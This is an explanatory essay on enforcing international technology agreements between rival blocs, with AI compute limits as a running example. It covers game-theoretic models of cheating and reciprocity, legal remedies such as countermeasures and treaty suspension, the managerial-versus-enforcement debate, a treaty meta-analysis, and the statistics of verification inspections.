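# Enforcing international technology agreements: verification, sanctions and compliance between groups of countries

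## What does enforcement mean without a world government?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have signed agreements to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. These agreements all need enforcement, meaning whatever makes breaking an agreement worse for a party than keeping it. Within a country, police and courts do this. No comparable authority exists over states, so only other governments can enforce an agreement against a government that breaks it, and they may be unable or unwilling to act.

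Some of the hardest cases involve blocs, groups of countries that coordinate their policy on a technology by treaty or informally. Suppose two rival blocs agree to hold back a dangerous but lucrative technology. Both are safer if they keep the agreement, but each would do even better by developing the technology while the other held back. Neither can force the other into court or send officers into its laboratories.

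### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are invented, higher is better, and Bloc A's score comes first in each cell.

| | Bloc B complies | Bloc B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bloc A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 for complying and 5 for cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 for complying and 1 for cheating. A does better by cheating either way, and so does B, so both cheat and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both complied. This can happen without malice on either side, as long as each bloc expects the other to reason the same way.

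Enforcement works by subtracting a penalty from the cheater's score. Once the penalty exceeds 2 points, cheating on a faithful partner brings in less than 3, and complying becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. In the table, a lone cheater gains 2 and its victim loses 3, but the penalty only has to exceed the cheater's gain. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) similarly argue that punishment under trade treaties must take away at least what the offender gained, whether or not that is fair. Blocs that deal with each other year after year can also deter cheating by threatening to end cooperation, if they care enough about the future.

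The scores are based on the assumption that each bloc cares about its own total, which may not be true of rivals. A bloc that cares only about its lead over the other gains nothing from an agreement that moves the scores from 1–1 to 3–3, because the gap is zero either way. Real rivals presumably care about both their total and their lead.

Artificial intelligence (AI) now puts the United States and China in something like this position. Companies build the most capable AI models by training them, an enormous calculation that runs on many thousands of specialized chips in data centers. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Using the finished model to answer people's requests is a separate calculation, called inference, that also needs chips. Chips are physical goods that have to be manufactured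 and shipped, while weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

In 2025 lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from their more ambitious AI rules, as each government tried not to fall behind the other, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) similarly argues that major states hesitate to regulate heavily without credible assurance that their competitors will too. Each fears regulating while the other does not, the outcome scored 0 in the table.

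### Five steps: detect, attribute, judge, respond, restore

Suppose the two blocs have agreed to limit the size of the models anyone may train, and a company in one of Bloc B's member countries secretly trains a bigger one. Bloc A must detect the training run, attribute it to a state, judge that it broke the agreement, respond, and restore what the breach upset. Enforcement can fail at any of these steps.

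Parties detect violations through verification, the processes by which they judge whether others are complying. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification mechanisms should "make it difficult to lie without getting caught". That standard is hard to meet if, as the paper assumes, a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.

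Attributing an act to a state takes more than knowing where it happened. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company acting on its own is not covered, so in the example the company's home government may not have breached any obligation. Negotiators can close this gap by having each government promise to prevent oversized training runs on its territory. The government is then in breach as soon as such a run begins.

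Judging a violation requires evidence that others believe. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to persuade its allies, many of whom concluded that they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds, fairly, that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment.

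A government that detects a breach sometimes does not want it judged. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* uses declassified documents on nuclear proliferation to show that American leaders deliberately obscured violations when they believed that the offender's progress was irreversible and that other states would follow its example.

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of being caught does not deter anyone who expects to come out ahead anyway. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences of a violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé thought little of world opinion because people soon forget. He also thought that restoring the military balance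 was a weak deterrent because, as Roberts relates, a cheater who expects no worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the payoff table, restoration gives both blocs 1. This is a loss for a bloc that wanted the agreement, which gave it 3, but a bloc that signed intending to cheat never counted on the 3 and loses nothing by trying for a 5.

Restoration also has a legal meaning under the 2001 Articles. The offending state must stop the violation, give assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Full reparation means putting things back as they were, unless this is materially impossible or wildly disproportionate, and paying compensation for any remaining damage. A government can return a shipment of chips, but it cannot reliably recall a model's weights once copies have spread.

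Some proposals for AI would build part of this sequence into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two designs. In the first, added hardware lets states verify each other's conduct, on the understanding that the others will retaliate by other means against a state that breaks the rules or stops proving that it keeps them. In the second, the states agree on common rules and the chips enforce them. The first design leaves the response to governments, so the hesitation described above still applies.

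### Compliance, participation and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires of its members. A high compliance rate may not show that enforcement works. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, the degree to which a rule changes behavior in the desired direction. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. Even the compliance record was unreliable, since the Soviet Union seems to have falsified its figures. By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits, but traffic probably moves more slowly than it would without them.

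This distinction matters for an old argument about whether treaties need punishment. Downs and colleagues were replying to what they call the managerial school. Its scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, that punishment has little to do with it, and that lapses usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They inferred that help and discussion would do more good than threats. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but dispute the inference. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts its mistakes, finds no increase, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. In fact, the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep without much policing.

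Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to go beyond what they would have done without it. By that measure SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was shallow because it allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if few important agreements resemble a prisoner's dilemma, and that nobody can observe governments' true payoffs directly. The managerial school may well be right about rules that states gain little by breaking, but a limit on a technology that two rivals are racing to build is unlikely to be one of them.

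Getting countries to join an agreement is a separate problem from getting them to comply with it. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A country that stays out therefore cannot violate the agreement, however much damage it does. Stricter terms require more of the countries that join, which gives reluctant states more reason to stay out.

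### Lawful responses to a breach

The mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly act that would have been lawful in any case, such as cutting off discretionary aid. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, considers it weak because it is lawful anyway. That judgment seems hasty where one side controls something scarce that it never promised to sell.

A wronged state can also stop performing its own side of the bargain. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other may end it or suspend it in whole or in part. With more parties the rules are tighter:

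- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either toward the offender alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any party may suspend its own performance altogether if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, because nobody can expect the rest to stay disarmed while one party arms.

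Countermeasures reach further, because they can affect obligations unrelated to the broken agreement. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's breach. For example, a state might suspend a trade concession that it owes the offender. Under the 2001 Articles, the state must first call on the offender to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, be as reversible as possible, and end when the offender complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It must also be proportionate, and a state that takes a disproportionate measure may itself become responsible for a wrong, according to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*.

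Only an injured state clearly has this right. Under the 2001 Articles, a state is injured if the offender owed it the obligation individually, if the breach of a shared obligation specially affects it, or if such a breach radically changes every other party's position. Breaching a limit on an AI race would plausibly meet the last condition, in which case every other party would be injured and could act.

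The law is unsettled for other shared obligations. The 2001 Articles let any member of the group demand that the offender stop, but leave open whether uninjured members may take countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds insufficient evidence of such a right so far, though support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

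Courts offer limited help with enforcement. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only if every state in the case has consented to its jurisdiction (Congressional Research Service, *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, 2025). Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, the losing state must obey the judgment. If it does not, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The Council has never done so (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, 2025). China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision, and the United States blocked enforcement of the judgment that Nicaragua won against it in the 1980s.

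Garay and colleagues think compliance with the Court's decisions remains strong overall, even though Myanmar, Russia and Israel have largely ignored its recent emergency orders. They propose that every state should be free to enforce the Court's decisions, because defying the Court wrongs all states. This would get around the veto but not the consent requirement. In an agreement between the United States and China, either side could still veto enforcement unless the negotiators wrote a way around the veto into the text, as those of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to do.

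Wronged states have quite a few options on paper, but Yang observes that they seldom use them and that the great majority of treaty violations go unanswered. In the first thirty years of the convention on trade in endangered species, several countries committed significant violations, but no party took a dispute through the treaty's formal procedure.

### Inside a bloc, between blocs, and against outsiders

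How much these tools can do depends on who made the rules and who is breaking them. Members of a bloc usually have ties beyond the agreement in question. Downs and colleagues point to the European Union, whose members gave their common court more power to punish defections as their cooperation deepened. Suspension hurts a member when membership is valuable, but Yang notes that expulsion benefits the offender when membership is mostly a burden, as in many environmental treaties.

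Two rival blocs have few shared institutions to rely on. Each side judges the other's conduct for itself and enforces the agreement mainly through reciprocity. It keeps to the deal while the other side does, and withdraws the benefit when the other side does not.

When a bloc aims its rules at outsiders, it cannot accuse them of breaking an agreement they never made. They have committed no wrong that would justify a countermeasure, so the bloc can only withhold things it may lawfully refuse them. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way. Its members may not sell certain chemicals to states that stay outside, which Roberts describes as a penalty for not joining. Outsiders can also decline to help enforce a bloc's measures. Lim and Mitchell observe in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations* that many developing and non-Western states refused to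 take part in the Western sanctions on Russia, though quite a few of them condemned the invasion.

A bloc also raises problems that a single state does not, such as who can speak for it. A formal organization may be able to sign a treaty itself, and lawyers drafted the *1986 VCLTIO* for such treaties. An informal coalition has nobody to sign on its behalf, so each member binds only itself. Even a tightly organized bloc may be unsure what it is entitled to do. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, legal experts from EU governments debated whether they could take countermeasures on another country's behalf. They then asked the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, for advice, and it responded with *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022).

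Under the 2001 Articles, each state is responsible for its own wrongs and for knowingly assisting another's, but not for a breach merely because it belongs to the same bloc as the state that committed it. So if one member of Bloc B cheats, Bloc A may aim countermeasures at that member only. The Articles leave open the responsibility of international organizations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, Bloc A can suspend the agreement toward the cheater or, if the breach is grave enough, stop performing it altogether. The general rules do not let Bloc A suspend the agreement toward all of Bloc B while continuing it with everyone else, but negotiators are free to write that option into the treaty.

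Punishment also hurts the punisher, through lost trade or retaliation, while every member benefits from the restored agreement. Yang therefore treats enforcement as a public good, which benefits everyone but which each member would rather have others provide. According to *Countermeasures of Others*, a few governments have suggested, mostly in statements about cyberattacks, that allies may take countermeasures together. The World Trade Organization can approve retaliation, but the injured country has to carry it out. Members are less willing to act against distant violators. Roberts found in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states had shown about as little interest in doing so with Iraq.

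## When is the threat of retaliation enough?

Two rival blocs can do little to enforce an agreement with each other except threaten to stop complying themselves. Whether that threat is enough depends on how much a bloc would gain by cheating, how likely the other is to notice, and how much the cheater cares about the future.

### Reciprocity

The best-known form of reciprocity is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the other side did in the previous one. The player therefore never cheats first, retaliates at once, and resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), after it won tournaments he ran in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other.

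Governments that share an interest may still need the threat of retaliation to cooperate. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) separates cooperation from harmony, in which governments happen to help one another by pursuing their own interests. Harmony is rare even in trade. Consumers everywhere gain from cheap imports, but governments still protect the industries that would lose. To cooperate, governments therefore have to change what they would otherwise do, and they usually need some inducement. Drawing on Axelrod and on studies of international crises, Keohane concludes that mixing threats and punishments with promises and rewards works better than persuasion and good example alone. He also argues that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create.

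Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, argues that without a world government, cooperation has to come from something compatible with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity is compatible with both because each government controls only its own conduct. Keohane distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a government follows general standards and trusts that the group will treat it well over time. Rival blocs presumably have to rely on specific reciprocity because they have little of that trust.

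Countries can retaliate without copying the offense. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that they can punish overfishing by charging a fine, withdrawing some of their diplomats or halting talks on an unrelated subject. The treaty does not have to mention the punishment. Some agreements need no threat. For example, once banks everywhere follow the same procedure for international transfers, no country gains by switching to another.

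### How much the future has to matter

Suppose the two blocs face the choice in the payoff table every year. Both comply until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then neither ever complies again. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. It is harsher than tit-for-tat, and it gives the blocs the strongest threat they can make just by withdrawing from the agreement.

Let T be the score for cheating alone (5 in the table), R the score for joint compliance (3) and P the score for joint cheating (1). Let q be the chance that the other bloc discovers cheating in the year it happens. Let d be the weight that a government puts on next year's score compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

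A bloc that always complies gets R every year. With later years discounted, its total is R + dR + d²R + …, which equals R/(1 − d). Once cooperation has ended, it gets P every year instead, for a total of P/(1 − d).

If the bloc cheats this year, it gets T immediately. With chance q the other side finds out, and from next year both get P forever. With chance 1 − q nobody notices and the agreement continues. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

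R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d × [q × P/(1 − d) + (1 − q) × R/(1 − d)]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

Here T − R is the immediate gain from cheating, and R − P is what each later year without the agreement costs. Solving for d gives the condition for the deal to hold:

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q × (R − P))

The same condition covers a bloc that plans to cheat every year until it is caught, because it faces the same choice each year.

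| Score for cheating alone (T) | Chance of discovery each year (q) | Smallest d at which the deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

In the second row, with d at 0.8, always complying is worth 3/0.2, or 15. Cheating is worth 5 now plus 0.8 times the expected value of the future, which has a one-in-four chance of being worth 5 and a three-in-four chance of being worth 15. That also comes to 15, so the bloc is indifferent.

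In the last two rows, a side that cheats while the other complies gains a lasting lead. The extra 16 points represent what it keeps gaining from that lead, even after the agreement has collapsed. Whether AI would give anyone such a lead is disputed.

Downs and colleagues use a d of 0.95 in their calculations, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. At that value the deal holds in the first three rows and fails in the last. It would also hold in the last row if the chance of discovery rose from 25 to about 47 percent a year. Treaty organizations can help raise that chance by collecting information, as inspectors do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Dai (2002), scholars since the mid-1980s have largely seen international institutions as suppliers of the information needed for reciprocity.

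Better checking cannot save every deal, however. A government that expects to lose power soon, or fears a war, may have a d well below 0.95. If d is 0.9 and T is 21, the deal only just holds even when cheating is certain to be discovered. If T is any higher, no amount of checking is enough, and the blocs need a heavier punishment than losing the agreement.

Slow responses also weaken the threat. Each period in the calculation should be the time the other side takes to notice and react, rather than one year. If that takes ten years, a yearly d of 0.95 becomes about 0.6 per period. With T at 5, that is high enough for the threat to work if discovery is certain at the end of the ten years, but too low if the chance of discovery is one in four.

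Downs and colleagues use a similar model of a tariff treaty to show why ambitious agreements are harder to enforce. Without a treaty, each of two countries would charge tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat to end the treaty forever can't enforce a cut of more than 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the model's payoffs, but the pattern should hold wherever deeper limits make cheating more profitable.

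### False alarms, forgiveness and hard bargaining

So far we have assumed that nobody mistakes a complying bloc for a cheater. In practice, evidence is often poor, and Downs warns that under tit-for-tat, mistaking compliance for a violation can set off a spiral of retaliation. Under the grim strategy, one such mistake ends the agreement for good.

The condition can be adjusted for this. Let f be the chance each year that a bloc wrongly concludes that its complying partner has cheated. The smallest workable d becomes

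(T − R) / ((1 − f) × (T − R) + (q − f) × (R − P))

With T at 5 and q at 0.25, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm raises the smallest d that sustains the deal from 0.8 to 0.87. At 12.5 percent, the deal fails however much the blocs care about the future. False alarms make an honest bloc's future worth less, because the agreement may collapse anyway, and they narrow the difference between how the other side treats honest blocs and cheaters.

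Downs advises governments to demand more evidence before retaliating and to retaliate harder once they have it. The less certain their information, the more evidence they should require. This advice is sound but politically hard to follow, because a leader who waits for better evidence appears to ignore violations. Downs expects that some leaders will retaliate for violations that never took place, and that cooperation will break down more often than necessary.

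The threat to end cooperation forever is also hard to believe. After a breach, each bloc gets 1 a year without cooperation and 3 if cooperation resumes, so even the injured bloc gains by forgiving. A bloc that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the border and facing across its own territory. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the American government raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on new arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government at first maintained that the radar tracked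 objects in space, but finally admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

Chayes and Chayes think the Americans held back because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defense system. That seems right, and it suggests that a threat to abandon an agreement entirely is credible only as a response to breaches that defeat its purpose.

Lesser breaches need a punishment that the injured side does not want to end early. One solution is to require the offender to comply for a year while the injured bloc does not, before cooperation resumes. In the payoff table, the offender gets 0 for that year and the injured bloc gets 5, after which both return to 3. If cheating is certain to be discovered, one such year deters it as long as d is at least two-thirds. Eliminating a radar at one's own expense is a mild version of this punishment.

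Governments may also want weak penalties because they might later want to break the rules themselves. Downs uses this to explain the penalties under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Leaders usually benefited from free trade, but they knew that in a severe recession they might want to protect an industry. They could not specify those occasions in advance without giving their rivals an excuse. So they settled for penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating and low enough to let them cheat when the political need was great.

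Patience can make an agreement harder to negotiate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over which of several deals to adopt, then have to enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A high d helps with enforcement, as in the condition above, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out during bargaining, because a better deal brings benefits over a long future. Fearon thinks this may help explain the long and costly standoffs in trade and arms control talks, which are puzzling if states that care about the future find cooperation easy. So a long-lasting agreement on AI might be both easier to enforce and harder to reach than a temporary one.

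### Do breaches come from cheating or from muddle?

The threat of retaliation matters less if governments rarely break agreements on purpose, as Chayes and Chayes argue in their article, a leading statement of the managerial school's position.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and give several reasons. Reassessing the pros and cons of every rule takes time, so officials follow the rule by default. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. And officials, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

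When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes blame three things more often than deliberate cheating, one of which is ambiguity. The SALT I agreement on long-range missiles banned deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote monitoring, yet the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them. GATT prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limit their sales to the United States. Lawyers could argue over whether either action was a violation. Of the many Soviet violations that the American government alleged each year, Chayes and Chayes consider only the Krasnoyarsk radar beyond dispute.

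Countries may also fail to comply because they lack the capacity. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required its members to report how much they consumed. Four years later only about half had fully complied, and a group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Wealthy governments also have limited capacity. Iraq's nuclear weapons program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably among the countries most willing and able to control such exports.

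The third cause is the time it takes to comply. The START treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to make its cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, and judging a country early in such a period can make its compliance look worse than it is.

For these problems Chayes and Chayes recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They also describe a process in which other parties repeatedly question a suspected offender and address each excuse it gives. An offender that runs out of excuses must either comply or openly defy the rule, an uncomfortable position even for a powerful state. They cite the Krasnoyarsk radar as an example.

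Downs and colleagues reply that most agreements ask too little to be a fair test, as in their school orchestra example. They also give cases in which confusion is a poor explanation for violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The treaty left some terms undefined, such as "naval base", but it set the tonnage limit as a specific number. GATT members who subsidized or protected favored industries mostly knew that they were disappointing their partners. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, wealthy states could have monitored their own fishing fleets but saw little reason to do so when other states would ignore the rules anyway.

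In his 1998 article, Downs adds that ambiguity and incapacity can be choices. Negotiators often leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, so a request to clarify it only reopens the argument. Governments also decide how much money and attention to devote to carrying out a treaty. If violators receive aid, other countries may conclude that falling short is not so bad.

Downs also disputes what the managerial school infers from the fact that governments hardly ever impose the penalties in their treaties. Successful deterrence could equally explain this, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Governments may also settle a dispute informally because they know what a formal case would bring, much as defendants accept plea bargains.

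To get around this problem, Downs and two colleagues looked at which agreements governments chose to give penalties. They examined fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed:

- Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration.
- Five had provisions too vague to classify.
- Ten named a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or enforcement through domestic law.

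They then estimated how much each agreement had changed its members' behavior since signing. The correlation between that change and the strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Downs calls the measure "admittedly crude". We would expect this result if governments believe that demanding agreements need penalties. It does not prove that the penalties caused the changes, because governments that care about a problem may both write stronger penalties and do more about it.

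Chayes and Chayes's own examples include a good deal of pressure. They report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other treaty members suggested that they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto. In the 1970s, American pressure also ended South Korean and Taiwanese programs to build nuclear fuel reprocessing plants. These examples are consistent with their argument, which allows for coercion in serious cases, but an agreement between rivals is concerned with exactly those cases.

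The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty and START are also awkward cases for the enforcement side. The INF Treaty eliminated a category of missiles, and START cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. Both were deep agreements without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that one cannot judge their depth by comparing them with the conduct of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That reply is weaker for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Both agreements did rely on reciprocity, since each side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other had cheated.

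Both sides cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but nobody could easily check what captains did at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast water tanks on new tankers, and almost all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the new rule being easy for port authorities to check. Downs and colleagues point out that the authorities could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Both explanations are probably right, because a missing tank was almost certain to be detected and the penalty was large enough to deter shipowners.

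Management and enforcement have different roles in the model. Clearer rules and better data raise q, the chance of catching cheaters, and reduce false alarms. They deter cheating only if the offender also loses something when caught, because q multiplies R − P in the condition and has no effect when R − P is zero. When a government wants to comply but cannot, as may be true of some of the rivals' smaller partners, the right response is to help it build capacity.

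Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have, in their view, done more for cooperation and compliance than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they add that governments know far less about how to bring about such changes than how to threaten penalties.

### Comparing treaties statistically

Researchers have also tried to answer the question by pooling studies of many treaties. In the broadest attempt, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* and found 224 studies that used numerical data to evaluate a treaty's impact. Of these, 82 reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. They covered 53 treaties and gave 199 estimates of the treaties' effects.

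Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Hoffman and colleagues found no significant overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended, with studies linking the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

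The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed any link to better results. Poirier defined enforcement fairly narrowly in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, saying the treaty must provide for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without such a clause. The researchers had included enforcement among the planned comparisons in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they chose to highlight it only after seeing the results.

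The study appears to support Downs and colleagues, but its weaknesses make that conclusion risky. Transparency, which the managerial school values highly, made no measurable difference on its own. One would expect this if discovery deters only cheaters who have something to lose.

 

Countries choose which treaties to join, and negotiators choose which ones get penalties. Governments may add enforcement clauses mainly where they already intend to act, so a clause could look effective even if it did nothing. Poirier and Hoffman report larger treaty effects at signing than after ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments could equally be signing when they have already decided to change.

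Results on subjects as different as trade flows, child labor and pollution are also difficult to combine. The team converted them to Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect differs from zero. A Z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so treaties on subjects with large datasets, as trade often has, may look more successful than they are. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no effect because too few rigorous studies exist. Security treaties are especially hard to study this way, since nobody can observe the wars or arms races that a treaty prevented.

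The review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out SALT, START, the INF Treaty and the ABM Treaty, the closest precedents for an agreement between two rival powers.

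## How much checking is enough?

In the model above, with d at 0.95, the yearly chance of detection, q, must be about 47 percent when T is 21, but only about 5 percent when T is 5. A government deciding how much checking it needs therefore has to estimate how much the other side could gain by cheating, as well as how reliable each method of checking is.

### Five ways to check

Methods of verification differ in how much access they need. Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), ranks them from remote sensing, the least intrusive, to unlimited on-site inspection. Five methods cover most of that range:

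- National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state uses to check others without their consent. They work well on large objects that stay in one place, such as missile silos. During the Cold War they could not show whether a country had chemical or biological weapons, as Chayes (2021) recounts in *Arms Control and Verification*, because analyzing what is inside a laboratory takes cooperation.
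- Declarations are a government's own lists of its sites, stocks or activities. They give the other parties something to check.
- In a routine inspection, officials visit declared sites, count what they find and compare it with the declaration.
- Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits, using seals, cameras or sensors at the site.
- In a challenge inspection, officials visit a site at short notice because another party finds it suspicious.

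Challenge inspections can be hard to obtain. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a government that asked for one would have to present evidence, some of it perhaps secret, and win 30 of the 51 votes on the Executive Council. If it lost, it might have to pay for the preparations and temporarily lose the right to ask again, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Even a host that lets inspectors in may show them very little. At North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, American and international officials could visit only three of the many buildings.

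Declarations are of little use unless someone also looks for what they leave out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, used to concentrate on the material and plants that governments had declared. In 1993, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries, it began a reform that, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), aimed to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires governments to report more.

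Counting fuel rods at a declared plant can show that a declaration is correct, but finding an undeclared plant takes other evidence and sometimes luck. Outsiders learned about most of Iraq's biological weapons program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a country declares 100 sites and does forbidden work at 5 of them. Inspectors choose 20 sites at random and always recognize forbidden work when they see it. The chance that the first site is clean is 95/100. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 94/99, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives a 32 percent chance that all 20 sites are clean, so the inspectors have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5.

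| Sites inspected | Chance of finding at least one, if 5 are illicit | Chance of finding it, if only 1 is illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48% | 12% |
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |

If q has to reach 47 percent, as in the harder case above, inspectors need 12 visits a year against five illicit sites but 48 against a single site. A cheat therefore gains by concentrating the work in one place, although a bigger site may be easier to spot by satellite.

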